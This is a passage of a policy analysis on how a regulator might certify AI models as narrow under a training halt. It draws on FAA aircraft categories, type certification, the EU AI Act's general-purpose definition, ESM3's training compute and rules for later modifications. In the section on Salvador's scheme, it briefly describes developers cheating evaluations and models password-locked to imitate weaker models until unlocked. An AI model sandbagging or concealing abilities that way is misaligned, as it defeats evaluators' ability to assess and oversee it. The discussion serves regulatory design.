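Some aircraft can get a type certificate on less evidence because they do only certain jobs. Section 21.25 creates a restricted category for "special purpose operations". The current list, from July 2025, names more than thirty, including crop spraying, cloud seeding, skywriting and hauling fuel in Alaska. Its last entry covers any other special purpose the FAA specifies, which gives the agency almost as much freedom as MIRI's "deemed safe" clause would give the Director-General.

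A new crop sprayer must meet the requirements of an ordinary category, except those the FAA finds inappropriate for spraying. For military aircraft, an acceptable service history with the armed forces can largely replace compliance with the civil rules. Either way, the applicant must show that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe when pilots keep to the limits for its intended use.

Under a separate operating rule, 14 CFR 91.313, a restricted aircraft may fly only for its special purpose and closely related work. It can't carry paying passengers and ordinarily has to keep away from densely populated areas. The FAA had to change its operating rules to let owners take these aircraft to trade shows, as part of the 2025 reforms summarized in its *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*.

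The restricted category is probably the closest thing in the three regimes to a narrow-AI exemption, but it does not depend on what the aircraft is unable to do. A crop sprayer can fly over a city, and nobody certifies that it cannot. The lower standard of proof makes sense because a crash in a field would probably hurt only the pilot, and because people would notice a crop sprayer over a city.

Under a halt, developers could be offered a similar bargain. A model that outlines tumours might get lighter testing if it stayed on approved servers, accepted only scans as input and kept logs for inspectors. The certificate would cover the model's confinement, which inspectors could check without knowing everything the model can do. As with the scope test proposed for medical devices, this works only while the owner controls the weights. Unlike a thief who takes one crop sprayer, someone who copies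 the weights can run as many instances as they have chips for, outside all the limits.

The certifier would also need to choose carefully which requirements to waive. It could reasonably skip tests of political bias for a model that outputs only the positions of atoms, but it couldn't skip a test of coding ability just because coding has nothing to do with proteins.

### Light-sport aircraft: from weight to stall speed

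The FAA created the light-sport category in 2004 for small recreational aircraft. Aircraft in this category don't need a type certificate. The maker declares that the aircraft meets industry standards, and the FAA doesn't approve each design (DLA Piper, *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule*, 2025). According to the FAA, only a committee of ASTM, a standards organisation, now writes those standards. The category is therefore an exemption from the process above, and the FAA had to decide which aircraft were harmless enough to qualify.

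The FAA at first relied heavily on weight to define light-sport aircraft. In July 2025 it replaced the weight limit by issuing *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), a rule known as MOSAIC. The rule follows what the agency calls the safety continuum, the principle that certification should become more rigorous as the risk to the public rises. It also separates the limits for the aircraft from the limits on what sport pilots, who hold a licence created for this category, may fly.

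The old and new airplane figures below are from a chart by the FAA (2025) and an FAA fact sheet, except for the new top speed, which is from AVweb's *MOSAIC Expands Sport Pilot Privileges, LSA Criteria*.

| Limit | 2004 category | Light-sport airplanes since July 2026 | Airplanes for sport pilots since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1,320 lb (1,430 lb for seaplanes) | None | None |
| Stall speed | 45 knots, flaps up | 61 knots, flaps down | 59 knots, flaps up |
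| Top speed | 120 knots | 250 knots | None |
| Seats | 2 | 4 | 4, but only 2 people aboard |

An aircraft's weight is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. The FAA concluded that the weight limit was hindering safer designs and equipment, since a stronger cabin or a parachute makes an aircraft heavier.

Stall speed is the lowest speed at which the wings can still hold the aircraft up. It has a closer connection to harm because it largely determines how fast the pilot has to land. The standard formula is

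V = √(2W / ρSC)

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ is the density of the air, S is the area of the wings and C is the highest lift coefficient the wings can reach. If a designer doubles both the weight and the wing area, the stall speed stays the same, so a heavier aircraft can still qualify. The energy that a crash has to absorb, per pound of aircraft, rises with the square of the speed. Going from 45 to 59 knots raises it by about 72%.

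That comparison uses the two flaps-up figures. Aerospace America described the change as going from 45 knots to 61, but, as Plane & Pilot's *MOSAIC* shows, the old limit applied with the flaps up and the new one applies with them down. Flaps add lift, so an airplane stalls at a lower speed with them down. An AI model's score also depends on the conditions of the test. The model may do badly on its own, better with software tools, and better still after a few hours of fine-tuning. A limit on measured ability would mean little unless the rule specified which of these conditions applied.

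MIRI's ceiling on computation is much like the old weight limit. The FAA's experience suggests that a halt could start with a limit on computation and later replace it with a limit on what a model can do, which Scher and colleagues would have preferred. But the FAA took 21 years to make the change, and it justified the wider category by the good safety record of aircraft in the narrower one. Supporters of a halt would be reluctant to collect that kind of evidence by trial and error.

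The larger difficulty is that nobody has found a measure of an AI model's breadth comparable to stall speed. Engineers can calculate an airplane's stall speed from its design and then confirm it in flight, but breadth has no such formula and no agreed unit. Even stall speed is partly a proxy. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, a briefing for pilots, the agency chose the 59-knot limit to restrict weight and cruising speed indirectly. It had proposed lower stall speeds and raised them after receiving more than 1,300 public comments, and AI companies would no doubt comment on a proposed breadth limit too.

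An AI certifier should copy the part of the pilot rule that lets a sport pilot fly an airplane only if the airplane has met the limits continuously since its original certification. An owner can't make an airplane eligible by lowering its stall speed from 65 knots to 58 or by removing seats. A narrowness certifier could likewise reject any general model whose developer had later trained it to refuse requests outside one field or tried to delete its other abilities. This would exclude a few models that had become narrow, but the certifier would not have to judge whether each deletion had worked.

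### Approving a part and approving its installation

The FAA approves many aircraft parts separately from the aircraft. For equipment such as radios and seats, it publishes minimum performance standards called technical standard orders. A manufacturer whose product meets the standard can get an authorisation to make it. Installing the product in an aircraft needs its own approval, because a radio might pass every bench test and still interfere with the compass in a particular cockpit. Under Part 21 in the eCFR, a company with a type certificate for an engine must likewise get separate approval to install it on a certified aircraft.

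Suppose a certifier correctly finds that a model designs proteins and does nothing else. Another company then connects it to a general language model that can plan experiments and order materials. Neither model has changed, but together they can do things that neither could do alone. A narrowness certificate should therefore state that it covers only the model and that any larger system containing it needs a separate assessment.

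The insulin app UpDoc is the opposite case, a narrow product with a language model inside it. A halt would probably need both kinds of approval, as aviation does.

It would have more trouble enforcing the second kind. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate as well as a type certificate for its design, so the FAA has a chance to check what is on board. A programmer can connect two models in an afternoon without anyone's approval. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would monitor training runs, but connecting models involves no training, so they might never learn of it.

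### A type certificate for frontier models

In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador adapts type certification to the most capable AI models. He chose aviation partly for its safety record, as American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths between 2010 and when he wrote. A collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people, although not because of any known flaw in the airliner's design. The scheme has a hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2024, no model was known to have used that much.

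A developer would first apply for a training authorisation, describing the model, its training data and the security of the data centres. The developer would also predict how well the model will perform at several checkpoints during training, with a margin of error for each. Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, because if they guess too high they have to pay for security they don't need, and if they guess too low the regulator may pause the run. Salvador gives the extreme example of a model that is already as good as any in the world a third of the way through training.

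While the model trains, the regulator and the developer write the certification basis. Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and reliably testable, and the full list to be enough to show that the model is ready for release. Novel features would bring special conditions. For example, if a model turned out to be able to browse the web, the developer might have to prove that it obeys robots.txt files, which site owners use to tell automated visitors what to stay out of.

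In the next stage, compliance showing, the developer runs the agreed tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without revealing which ones. If the model passes, the developer receives a deployment card, the counterpart of an aircraft's operating limitations. The card lists the conditions under which the developer may release the model, and any other release is illegal.

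Salvador grades twelve difficulties as shallow, blurry or deep, and puts five in the deepest group. Two of these concern the certification basis. The FAA's rules reflect decades of accidents, but AI regulators would have to list dangers that may not have happened yet. Several faults that look harmless might also combine into a serious one. Even if the list is good, tests of AI models may not be reliable enough to prove that a model meets rules based on it. The FAA can require a commercial space launch to have an expected number of casualties no higher than 0.0001 from certain hazards, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

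The third deep difficulty is that developers could cheat. A company might get one model approved and release another, or secretly use an unapproved model internally. Researchers have also shown that a developer can lock a model with a password, so that it imitates a weaker model until someone enters the password.

Fourth, the threshold goes out of date. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would want both to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable and to lower it to catch cheaper models that are just as dangerous. Fifth, the delays could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

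### The same scheme with narrowness as the requirement

Salvador's scheme would give a developer a training authorisation at the start and a certificate only after testing. The authorisation would be the most useful part for a halt, because it would ease the timing problem with MIRI's carve-outs. A developer of a protein model could predict that its scores in language, arithmetic and coding would stay no better than guessing throughout the run, even after a fixed amount of fine-tuning on those subjects. Inspectors would check the prediction at each checkpoint and stop the run if the scores began to climb.

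Certifying narrow models would be much more work than certifying frontier models. Salvador rates the number of companies and the burden on small ones as shallow problems, because few can afford to train a frontier model. But hospitals, carmakers and university laboratories train narrow models, and many of them could afford a training run large enough to need approval under MIRI's treaty. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, and a narrowness certifier might need a similar number.

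The certification basis would also change. A safety regulator lists the ways a model could cause harm, whereas a narrowness certifier would have to list everything outside the model's field, and that list has no natural end. The certifier would not have to predict which of those abilities might be dangerous, though. Cheating would be harder to deal with, because a developer seeking a narrowness certificate benefits from every ability the tests miss. Salvador would have testers draw out a model's abilities with the methods available to people in the setting where the developer plans to release it. To certify narrowness, testers would need to try whatever someone with a copy of the weights could do.

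Salvador also lets a developer whose model fails a requirement change where and how it will release the model, and expects many developers to prefer this to changing the model itself. A frontier model that is too risky for the public might still get a card for use by a company's own trusted staff. A certifier could accept such a change under a scheme like the restricted category, where the certificate is about confinement. The change would not be evidence of narrowness, because a model that can write code can still do so on a private server.

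## How EU law separates general-purpose from narrow models

Under EU law, too, a developer can't make a general model narrow by changing how it releases the model. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model, and the definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Few jurisdictions define generality, and this definition is the closest thing in force to a legal test of narrowness. The Act has no category of narrow models, so a model counts as narrow only by falling outside the definition.

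### The definition and its recitals

A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

This definition depends on what a model is "capable" of, so it is a better starting point for a narrowness certifier than medical device law, which relies on the maker's stated purpose. But the research exclusion would have to be removed, because a halt is meant to stop training, and under the exclusion a laboratory could train a very general model and study it for years without ever placing it on the market.

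The definition sets no numerical threshold, but the recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain their reasons, give some guidance. Under recital 97, the essential features are generality and the ability to do many tasks, and a model is distinct from the larger system that contains it. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

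### A threshold with exceptions both ways

The European Commission enforces this part of the Act and set out its reading in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It decided that a precise list of the abilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose wasn't feasible, because the models and their uses vary so much. It also wanted conditions that developers could check easily. It therefore settled on an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

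1. The developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train the model.
2. The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of data, such as fragments of words) that the model processes. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission considered this amount of computation typical for a model of that size trained on a large amount of data.

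The Commission's draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it to 10²³ because the reference models below that figure came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it thought unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The change was therefore a judgement about whom to regulate, and the Commission cited no evidence that models become general between the two figures.

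The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses, but the Commission considered them flexible enough to include as general-purpose models.

In exceptional cases, a model can meet the criterion without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it, depending on whether it both has significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy and may consider benchmarks later. Its guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

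The guidelines work through ten examples. All but one of the hypothetical models took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| Model | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text with 10²² FLOP, can't do many tasks | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | Not if it does only this |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | Not if it does only this |
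| Sharpens images | Yes | Not if it does only this |
| Fills in damaged images | Yes | Not if it does only this |
| Writes music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | Not if it does only this |
| Makes sound effects and poor-quality speech | Yes | Not if it does only this |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No, if it does only this |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No, if it does only this |

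The chess and weather models are easy to classify because they don't produce language, or images from text. The image sharpener is an odd example because it starts from an image, and the criterion mentions only images made from text. The transcriber is harder to classify because it produces text and used ten times the compute threshold, so the criterion indicates that it is general-purpose. It counts as narrow only "if the model can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks", and the Commission doesn't explain how to establish this. A developer would need to know which other tasks to try, how many, and what score would count as competent.

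Most of the examples also begin with a model "trained specifically for" one job. That phrase describes the developer's aim, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. A model that transcribes speech, for example, has to learn a good deal about which words tend to follow which, and some of that could be useful for other language tasks.

The sound-effects model is a slightly more useful example for a certifier, because it can speak but can't stay consistent over even a brief conversation. The Commission evidently thinks an ability has to reach some standard before it counts towards generality. A certifier would need the same rule, because almost any large model will do slightly better than chance on something outside its field. The certifier would also have to ask how much further training would make the model's speech consistent. The guidelines treat retraining separately, with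 a threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Aguirre counted DeepMind's MuZero as strong in generality, but a trained network that only plays games falls outside the EU definition, however many games it plays.

### The developer classifies its own model

No notified body or other outside assessor checks a developer's conclusion that its model is narrow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the guidelines as a way for companies to work out for themselves whether their models are general-purpose.

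Companies also don't have to report a decision that their model is not general-purpose. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what companies should submit to the AI Office, which carries out the Commission's supervision. The list includes notices about the most advanced models and reports of serious incidents. It has no entry for this decision, so the office may not know how many developers have made it, or why.

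The arrangement is tolerable because a general-purpose label brings fairly light duties for most developers. They have to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under a halt, the same label could end the project, so a developer would have far more reason to resolve doubts in its own favor, and a certifier would be unwise to allow that.

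Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, infers that the office expects companies to have checked the criteria already.

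*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, for example about computation.

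These requests went to companies that the office already regards as developers of general-purpose models. No public case seems to have tested a developer's claim that its model is narrow, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines since July 2025.

### A stricter procedure for the largest models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers and protecting it from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computation in advance, the notice can be due before training begins.

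A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the European Commission decides. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It also strongly advises developers to describe the architecture, training data, kinds of input and output, and the tools the model is likely to use. The Commission must hear the developer before rejecting the argument, and must give reasons for its decision either way. If it accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially.

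A narrowness certifier could copy most of this, using a computation threshold to decide which models to presume general. It should also copy the Commission's refusal to count safeguards. A developer can't avoid the systemic-risk label by adding filters or other protections, because the Commission considers the underlying risk unchanged.

The procedure, though, is for deciding whether a model is among the most advanced. That is easier than judging its breadth, because the Commission can compare the model's scores with those of the leading models but has no similar way to measure breadth.

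### ESM3 and a misplaced computation figure

ESM3, a protein model, is a good test of the definition because it does many things but stays within biology. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how ESM3 represents each protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. During training, the model learned to fill in randomly hidden parts of this information. A user can therefore supply any combination of the three and ask for the rest. For example, ESM3 can predict the structure of a known sequence, find a sequence for a desired structure, or design a protein around a few fixed atoms.

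*ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of the model, describes a laboratory test of its designs. The researchers gave the model the structure of a few amino acids from the core of a natural green fluorescent protein and had it design new fluorescent proteins. They made 96 of the designs and found one that glowed dimly and was unlike any known protein. The model then generated 96 more designs from that protein's sequence, and the best glowed about as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins. Only 58% of its sequence matched that of its nearest known relative.

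Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act should cover ESM3 but probably doesn't. They find the Act's text ambiguous and think the guidelines resolve the ambiguity against coverage. ESM3 generates amino acid sequences, but the criterion requires language, and the Commission's reasons for choosing language (its use in communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning) suggest that it meant human language.

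They also write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage, which is slightly too strong. Users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function, from a vocabulary of about 68,000 words and two-word phrases found in scientific descriptions. But it can't process or generate sentences, so the keywords hardly make it a language generator in the Commission's sense.

Their computation figure is a more serious mistake. ESM3 comes in three sizes, and Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. They report that its training took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the Commission's threshold. Even if the small model had processed all 771 billion tokens in the dataset, the formula above would give only

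6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Hayes and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOPs as the training compute for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters, so the figure does not apply to the downloadable model. The largest model processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats, for which the formula gives a close match of 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The downloadable model processed about 300 billion tokens.

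| Version of ESM3 | Training computation (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²³? | Under MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, downloadable | About 2.5 × 10²¹ | No | No permission needed |
| 7 billion parameters | About 2.4 × 10²² | No | Approval needed beforehand |
| 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Banned without a carve-out |

The downloadable version therefore fails both parts of the EU criterion, which strengthens the legal conclusion of Qureshi and colleagues but undermines one of their remedies. They suggest that the Commission could remove the language requirement from its guidelines. That would bring in the largest version, which users can reach only through the company's service, but the downloadable version, which worries the researchers most, would still be about forty times below the threshold.

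Under MIRI's treaty, the largest version would exceed the ban's computation threshold by 7% and need an exemption. The threshold would be hard to enforce at so small a margin. If developers could estimate their computation to within 30%, as the Commission allows, nobody could be sure whether the run was over it. EvolutionaryScale could also have stopped training slightly earlier and produced a model that was almost as good, just as narrow, and needed only the ordinary approval.

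### Whether breadth within one field counts

The largest ESM3 model meets the guidelines' computation criterion but not their language criterion. The Commission's exceptions can include models as well as exclude them, so the guidelines don't automatically rule it out. If it has significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks, it is general-purpose even without language. Qureshi and colleagues give this exception little weight when they conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to include biological models. The dispute is then over whether a model can be general within one field.

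There is a reasonable case that a model confined to one field, such as ESM3, can count as general-purpose. Article 3(63) requires distinct tasks and doesn't mention distinct fields. Qureshi and colleagues list five candidate tasks for ESM3: generating sequences, predicting structures, finding sequences that fold into a given structure, labelling functions, and designing proteins in repeated rounds. All three versions of ESM3 have more than the billion parameters in recital 98. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. That suggests lawmakers had biology in mind, although they may have been thinking of general models that can also read DNA.

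EvolutionaryScale observed that generalist models were overtaking specialist ones in many fields and saw the same patterns in biology. A company applying for a narrowness certificate would presumably describe its model differently.

On the other hand, the Act lists generality separately from the range of tasks, so generality presumably means more than performing several tasks. The examples in recital 99 all handle text, sound or pictures about any subject. The Commission also excludes models of weather and physical systems from the definition. A weather model can forecast rain, wind, heat and storm paths, so it would be hard to exclude if several related tasks were enough for generality.

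Qureshi and colleagues add that if a model with some human language, such as the song generator, is too narrow to qualify as general-purpose, then a model with none plainly is too. This doesn't follow, because the song generator is narrow only in that it just makes songs, and a model without any language could still do more kinds of work than the song generator does.

The number of tasks a model does depends on how finely the assessor divides them, so counting tasks won't settle the dispute. ESM3 does five tasks on the list above, but only one if the task is filling in the missing parts of a protein. By the same logic, a large language model does only one task, predicting the next token. Fields are just as hard to count, because protein design could be one field, or several if medicine, plastic recycling and clean energy are separate. A certifier would have to publish its list of tasks and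 fields before any developer applied, and accept that some of the divisions would be arbitrary.

The purpose of the exemption could help a certifier decide whether a model is narrow. If a halt is meant to prevent a system that can outthink people at nearly everything, ESM3's breadth within biology matters little, and the certifier could treat it as narrow. The text of the law would need to make this clear. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence refers to "domains or tasks", so one could argue that it covers a superhuman protein model that performs enough tasks.

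If the concern is biological weapons, whether a model is general-purpose matters much less, because a narrow model can also be dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They admit that this assessment was subjective and based on the model's documentation, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Still, the Act lets the Commission impose the duties for systemic risk only on general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues propose, among other things, amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. The drafters of a halt could likewise treat a model's danger and its generality as separate questions.

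Wang and colleagues, whose work on task-specific and general-purpose AI came up earlier, would rather avoid the classification problem by regulating applications instead of models. They think general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because people can adapt them to so many uses. For a protein model, that could mean rules for the laboratories that make the proteins it designs. A halt on training could not work this way, because the model is already trained by the time anyone builds an application on it.

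## Changes after certification

Developers keep training their models after release, and people who download a model often train it further. A narrowness certificate would apply only to the version the certifier examined. The certifier would therefore need a rule for which changes end the certificate and a way to detect those changes. Medical regulators, aviation authorities and the EU all have such rules. These rules rely on the maker still controlling the product or on whoever alters it being legally accountable, and both conditions may fail for a model that anyone can download.

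### When a changed device needs a new clearance

A company with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The federal rule, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), mentions changes in design, material, energy source and manufacturing process. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where the company generally needs approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

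The company makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant. If it decides that a change isn't, it records its reasons and sells the changed device. FDA guidance from 2017 gives companies a series of questions to ask about software changes. For example, a patch that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no new clearance, while a change that creates a new risk of serious harm usually does. The company has to compare the changed device with the version that the FDA last cleared, so small updates can add up to a significant change.

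A narrowness certifier should use the same fixed point of comparison, because it prevents the drift that chains of predicates allow. Letting the company make the first judgement about a change would be riskier for AI models than it is for medical devices. A device maker that misjudges a change may injure patients and be sued, whereas a model that has become broader is more useful, so its developer will probably get no complaints.

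### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Under these rules, a company that retrained its medical AI model every few months might need a new clearance each time. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve future changes together with the device. The company submits a predetermined change control plan and can later make the changes in the plan without another application.

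The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, how often it will make them, and whether software will apply them automatically. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

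The FDA wants a company's change plan to contain a small number of changes that the company can describe exactly and test. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. A company that departs from its plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the government can seize. A competitor that later uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated version.

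The FDA gives hypothetical examples of which changes would need a new application. In one, a program helps family doctors assess skin lesions and works with one particular camera. The company's plan covers adding smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, so it can add two new phones after testing them. Switching to a heat-sensing camera or selling a version directly to patients would need a new application because neither is in the plan.

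Another example is more relevant to narrowness. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan lets the company retrain it to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the company finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins, which the earlier version couldn't do. The company wants to advertise the new ability, and the FDA would require a new application.

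Nobody planned that ability, and the company noticed it only by testing the retrained model. The question arises in the example because the company wants to change the device's stated use. It is less clear what would happen if the company said nothing and kept selling the device as an alarm. A narrowness certifier would have to treat the new ability itself as the trigger, and require developers to look for new abilities after every update.

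A real plan covers Fibresolve, a program that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under the plan. The study team includes the program's maker. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 if those data are missing.

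The plan required that version 2 be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1. The researchers ran both on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The share of those 83 that the program detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share of the other 217 that it correctly identified as disease-free rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both gains could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Its lower end was well above the limit of −10, so the update passed.

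This test checks that a model hasn't become worse at its job, whereas a narrowness certifier would worry about it becoming better at other tasks. The company added a new type of network and new types of input, and had no reason to check whether the result could do anything besides diagnose lung disease. In a plan for a narrow model, the margin would have to be an upper limit, with the developer showing after each update that scores outside the model's field had risen by no more than a set amount. The certifier should apply that limit to the upper end of the confidence interval, because otherwise a developer could pass by running a test too small to detect an increase.

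### Major and minor changes to an aircraft

Under section 21.93 of the federal aviation regulations, a change to a type design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from some separate categories for noise and emissions. A company can make minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting supporting data. For a major change, it must show that the altered design meets the rules.

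The holder of the type certificate can have it amended to cover a major change. Anyone else needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the alteration and its effects on the aircraft. The company that wanted to put winglets on the Cessna 525 applied for one. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

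Supplemental certificates would suit AI models because third parties do so much of the modifying. If a hospital fine-tuned a certified scan reader on its own patients' data, it could apply for a supplemental certificate and take responsibility for the modified version, while the developer's certificate would still cover the original. In aviation, two alterations can each be safe alone but interfere with each other on the same aircraft, so the installer has to check that a new alteration is compatible with those already there. Two rounds of fine-tuning could interact in the same way, so the certifier would need to test them together.

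The other question is which version of the rules a changed aircraft must meet. Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, starts from the rules in force on the day the company applies for the change. The company may use older rules in three situations:

1. The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
2. The part of the aircraft in question is not affected by the change.
3. Meeting the newer rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

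The FAA must consider earlier design changes as well as the new one when it decides whether a change is significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Exceptions to current rules can let older rules apply for a long time. For example, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 by amending a type certificate from 1967.

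A certifier of AI models shouldn't keep accepting old test methods in this way, because they would go out of date much faster than aviation rules do. The exception for unaffected parts would also rarely apply, because fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout a network, whereas engineers can show that a new galley doesn't affect an aircraft's wings.

The clause about assumptions is the most useful one to copy. Suppose a certifier approves a model on the assumption that it will stay on the developer's servers, and the developer later decides to publish the weights. Publishing them would invalidate that assumption even though the weights haven't changed, so under a rule like section 21.101 the developer would need a new assessment first.

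### Substantial modification in the EU

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider defined them beforehand and described them in the technical documentation.

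The exception resembles the FDA's plans but is much vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act fits with device law, points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. If a provider could write only "further training on new data", the exception would cover almost any change.

There is little experience with the exception so far, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices to August 2028. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to add plans like the FDA's to device law itself. The paper welcomes the idea but objects that a plan covers only the changes a maker can foresee when applying, while innovative AI often changes in unforeseen ways. That objection is reasonable in medicine, where a model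 that can't adapt loses accuracy over time as patients and equipment change. Under a halt, however, unforeseen changes are the ones that most need a new review.

General-purpose models have a separate rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model that its developer trains further is still the same model, however much the training changes it. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

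A company that can't find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The European Commission made the threshold a proportion of the original computation because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. In its *General FAQ*, it presents this as an advantage, since most companies can fine-tune a model without the extra duties. Companies that exceed the threshold have to document only what they changed, unless the model poses systemic risk.

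The rule is a sensible way to decide who does the paperwork, but it would fail in two ways as a test of whether a model is still narrow. First, a developer could obtain a certificate and then train the same model into a general one, because under the rule a developer's own later training never produces a new model. Second, anyone else could train the model further with up to a third of the original computation before it counted as new, which is a very large allowance.

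### What the one-third rule would let through

The largest version of ESM3, the protein model, has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose someone had a copy and fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (98 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

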